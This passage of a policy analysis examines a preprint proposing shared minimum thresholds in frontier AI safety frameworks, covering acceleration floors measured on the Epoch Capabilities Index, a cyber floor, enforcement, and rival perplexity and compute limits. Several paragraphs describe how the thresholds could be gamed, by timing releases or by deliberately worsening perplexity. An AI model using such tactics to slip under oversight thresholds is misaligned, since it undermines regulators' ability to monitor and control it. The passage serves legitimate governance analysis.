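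The appendix to the preprint reaches the same answer algebraically. If r is a normal year's progress, Anthropic's threshold adds (2r − r) × 1 = r, and OpenAI's adds (5r − r) × 3/12 = r. The result also holds if ability grows by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount.

The equivalence assumes that "several months" means three and that progress in 2024 was as fast as in the longer period Anthropic used as its baseline. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold would add 24 months of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. If progress was faster in 2024 than in the baseline period, five times the 2024 pace is a higher bar than the calculation suggests.

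Even if both assumptions hold, equal totals do not make the thresholds interchangeable. The floor applies only above a certain speed, so a long period of slower acceleration would never cross it.

| Pace, and how long it lasts | Progress beyond the trend | Anthropic's doubling over a year | Proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the trend for 3 months, then normal | 12 months | Met | Met |
| 2 times the trend for 12 months | 12 months | Met | Not met |
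| 4 times the trend for 12 months | 36 months | Met | Not met |

In the last row, AI makes three extra years of progress in a single year without crossing the floor. Anterola and colleagues chose the more demanding condition so that every company had already accepted something at least as strict. They also consider it compatible with Google DeepMind's threshold, but that threshold refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which could fit almost any figure.

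#### Measuring a break in the trend

The method measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. It calculates a company's normal pace from its models in a fixed period, because a moving baseline would absorb each acceleration and the trend might never appear to break. It then divides the pace between the company's newest leading model and an earlier one, released at least three months before, by the normal pace.

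They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from a version of the index in Anthropic's system card. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview it rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year:

43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7

Mythos Preview was therefore below the floor and would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it. Compared with Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, the ratio was 3.3, still well short of 5.

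Each pace in this example comes from only two models, and the scores were read off a chart, so the ratio is imprecise. It also depends on the baseline. If the normal pace over a longer period had been 9 points a year, the ratio would have been 4.8, almost enough to cross the floor.

A company could also change its own result by timing its releases. Suppose a new model gains 30 points in 134 days, just enough to reach five times the trend. If the company released it after 268 days instead, the measured pace would fall to 2.5 times the trend. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to see models before release.

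The index cannot show why progress sped up. A company might simply have bought more computing power, but the companies' thresholds concern acceleration caused by AI. The paper argues that rapid progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it makes every other danger arrive sooner. That is a reasonable argument for a different threshold, but it weakens the claim that this one only measures what the companies have already agreed to.

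The floor is also backward-looking. A model's score reflects the research that produced it, which took place before the model could help. Anthropic's threshold takes into account progress the company expects, and in November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met the threshold as a company. Under the proposed floor, regulators would have to wait until the acceleration showed up in finished models.

### Whether a common minimum would raise standards

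The danger of a minimum is that companies come to treat it as sufficient. Anterola and colleagues intend their cyber floor to inform companies' thresholds, and say that a decision to release a model still needs a full assessment of risks and safeguards. A responsible company would use the floor that way, but another could still cite it to defend a weaker policy.

The effect of a common floor depends on where it is set. For cyberattacks, the floor would add a trigger at Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy has none, and at companies such as Cohere and Naver, which METR found had no capability thresholds. For AI research, the floor is the least demanding condition that the three leading companies share, so it would add nothing to their policies and might tempt Anthropic to give up its stricter doubling condition. Barring companies from loosening existing thresholds when they adopt the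 floor would remove most of this risk.

Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* criticises safety frameworks for setting specific quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. This criticism applies to the preprint's fivefold pace, taken from OpenAI's policy, and to the possible doubling for biology, taken from Anthropic's. It applies less to the cyber floor, because the change from no completions to some is an observed event. The article also points out that several models working together might cause a catastrophe, which the proposed floors could miss because they apply to one model at a time.

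#### Tests that wear out

A fixed test stops being useful once every leading model passes it. Anterola and colleagues rejected two tests for this reason. They also doubted a third, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, because in May 2026 few of its tasks were still too hard for the leading models. Their solution for AI research is an index to which new tests can be added as old ones become too easy. They cite evidence that the index's trend doesn't depend much on which tests it includes, but accept that researchers would have to recheck this with each addition.

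Replacing a test also changes the threshold. If a new cyber test were slightly easier than the old one, a model could cross the floor without being more capable than its predecessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, argues that any legal threshold for deciding which companies need auditing must be able to change as the technology does. A common floor needs the same flexibility, with a public date and explanation for every change. Running both tests on a few models would show how they compare.

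#### Who would enforce it

Anterola and colleagues call their cyber floor verifiable now but "not yet enforceable". An outside tester could check whether a model completes the simulated attack. Checking whether a company's safeguards keep out 98.5% of misuse, however, would require its data on customer vetting, broken filters and stolen accounts, and no organisation can compel every developer to provide that data. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a shared floor. Anterola and colleagues suggest the EU Code or a stronger Californian law as possible ways to enforce it.

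Since July, a shared standard has come closer, but how it would be enforced remains unsettled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulating body for US stockbrokers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. But FINRA operates under a federal regulator. A body without one could adopt a common minimum quickly, but would depend on its members' willingness to follow it.

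The AI Security Institute has the best test of any public institution, but it has ruled out setting a mandatory minimum. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), posted in October, the Institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help develop good practice that might later inform formal standards. On a policy page, OpenAI promises to build a voluntary effort on standards with other developers "with or without government support", including on when development should slow or stop.

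Governments can still act under existing law. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. A measured minimum could make such cases easier to argue, because a court would have a test result alongside competing views of which safeguards were "necessary".

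### Rival ways to measure

Jackson and colleagues instead favour estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked factors, such as an attacker's skill and the quality of a phishing message, in which the probability of each factor depends on those that lead to it. Researchers can combine expert opinion, test scores and crime data in one network, and revise the estimate when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the method on AI-assisted phishing.

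This approach would help with a fault that Anterola and colleagues acknowledge in their calculation. They add up the harm from ten types of attack as though each were separate, but criminals often use stolen passwords to launch ransomware. If 1% of password thefts lead to a ransomware attack, a network can include that link, so a change in the number of thefts also changes the estimate for ransomware. However, a network needs more probabilities than the simpler calculation, and many of them would also be guesses. The Frontier Model Forum's objection to risk thresholds, that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, applies to both methods.

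OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on more general limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If this is a natural logarithm, as is usual, it corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half.

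Pachocki's limits and the preprint's floors would trigger at different points. A specific dangerous act triggers a cyber floor, so a company knows which safeguards to strengthen. A limit on perplexity responds to general ability and could catch dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but it wouldn't identify them. Pachocki also notes that text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that level, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so it will be harder to judge where to set a limit.

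Critics raised practical objections on the day Pachocki published. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look much closer to any limit on perplexity per token. OpenAI researchers replied that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would be easy. Davidmanheim thought that a good-faith proposal should not leave rivals to explain why it needs adjusting.

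In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity without losing much useful ability. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would miss the effects of training after the initial training on text, which can make a model far more capable. Davidmanheim agreed about later training but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives. The cyber floor is less likely to miss the effects of later training because it is measured on the finished model.

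The proposal also lacks the details a standard would need. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that a later post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, says the first threshold should prioritize how well people can monitor a model. This narrows the subject of the milestone but does not set the required result.

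Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on computing power, which would also slow the research that makes later models stronger. A cap is easier to check than perplexity or a simulated attack, and it does not require agreement on which abilities are dangerous. But it would restrict harmless and dangerous research alike, and it would not determine which safeguards a company should apply to a dangerous model it already had.
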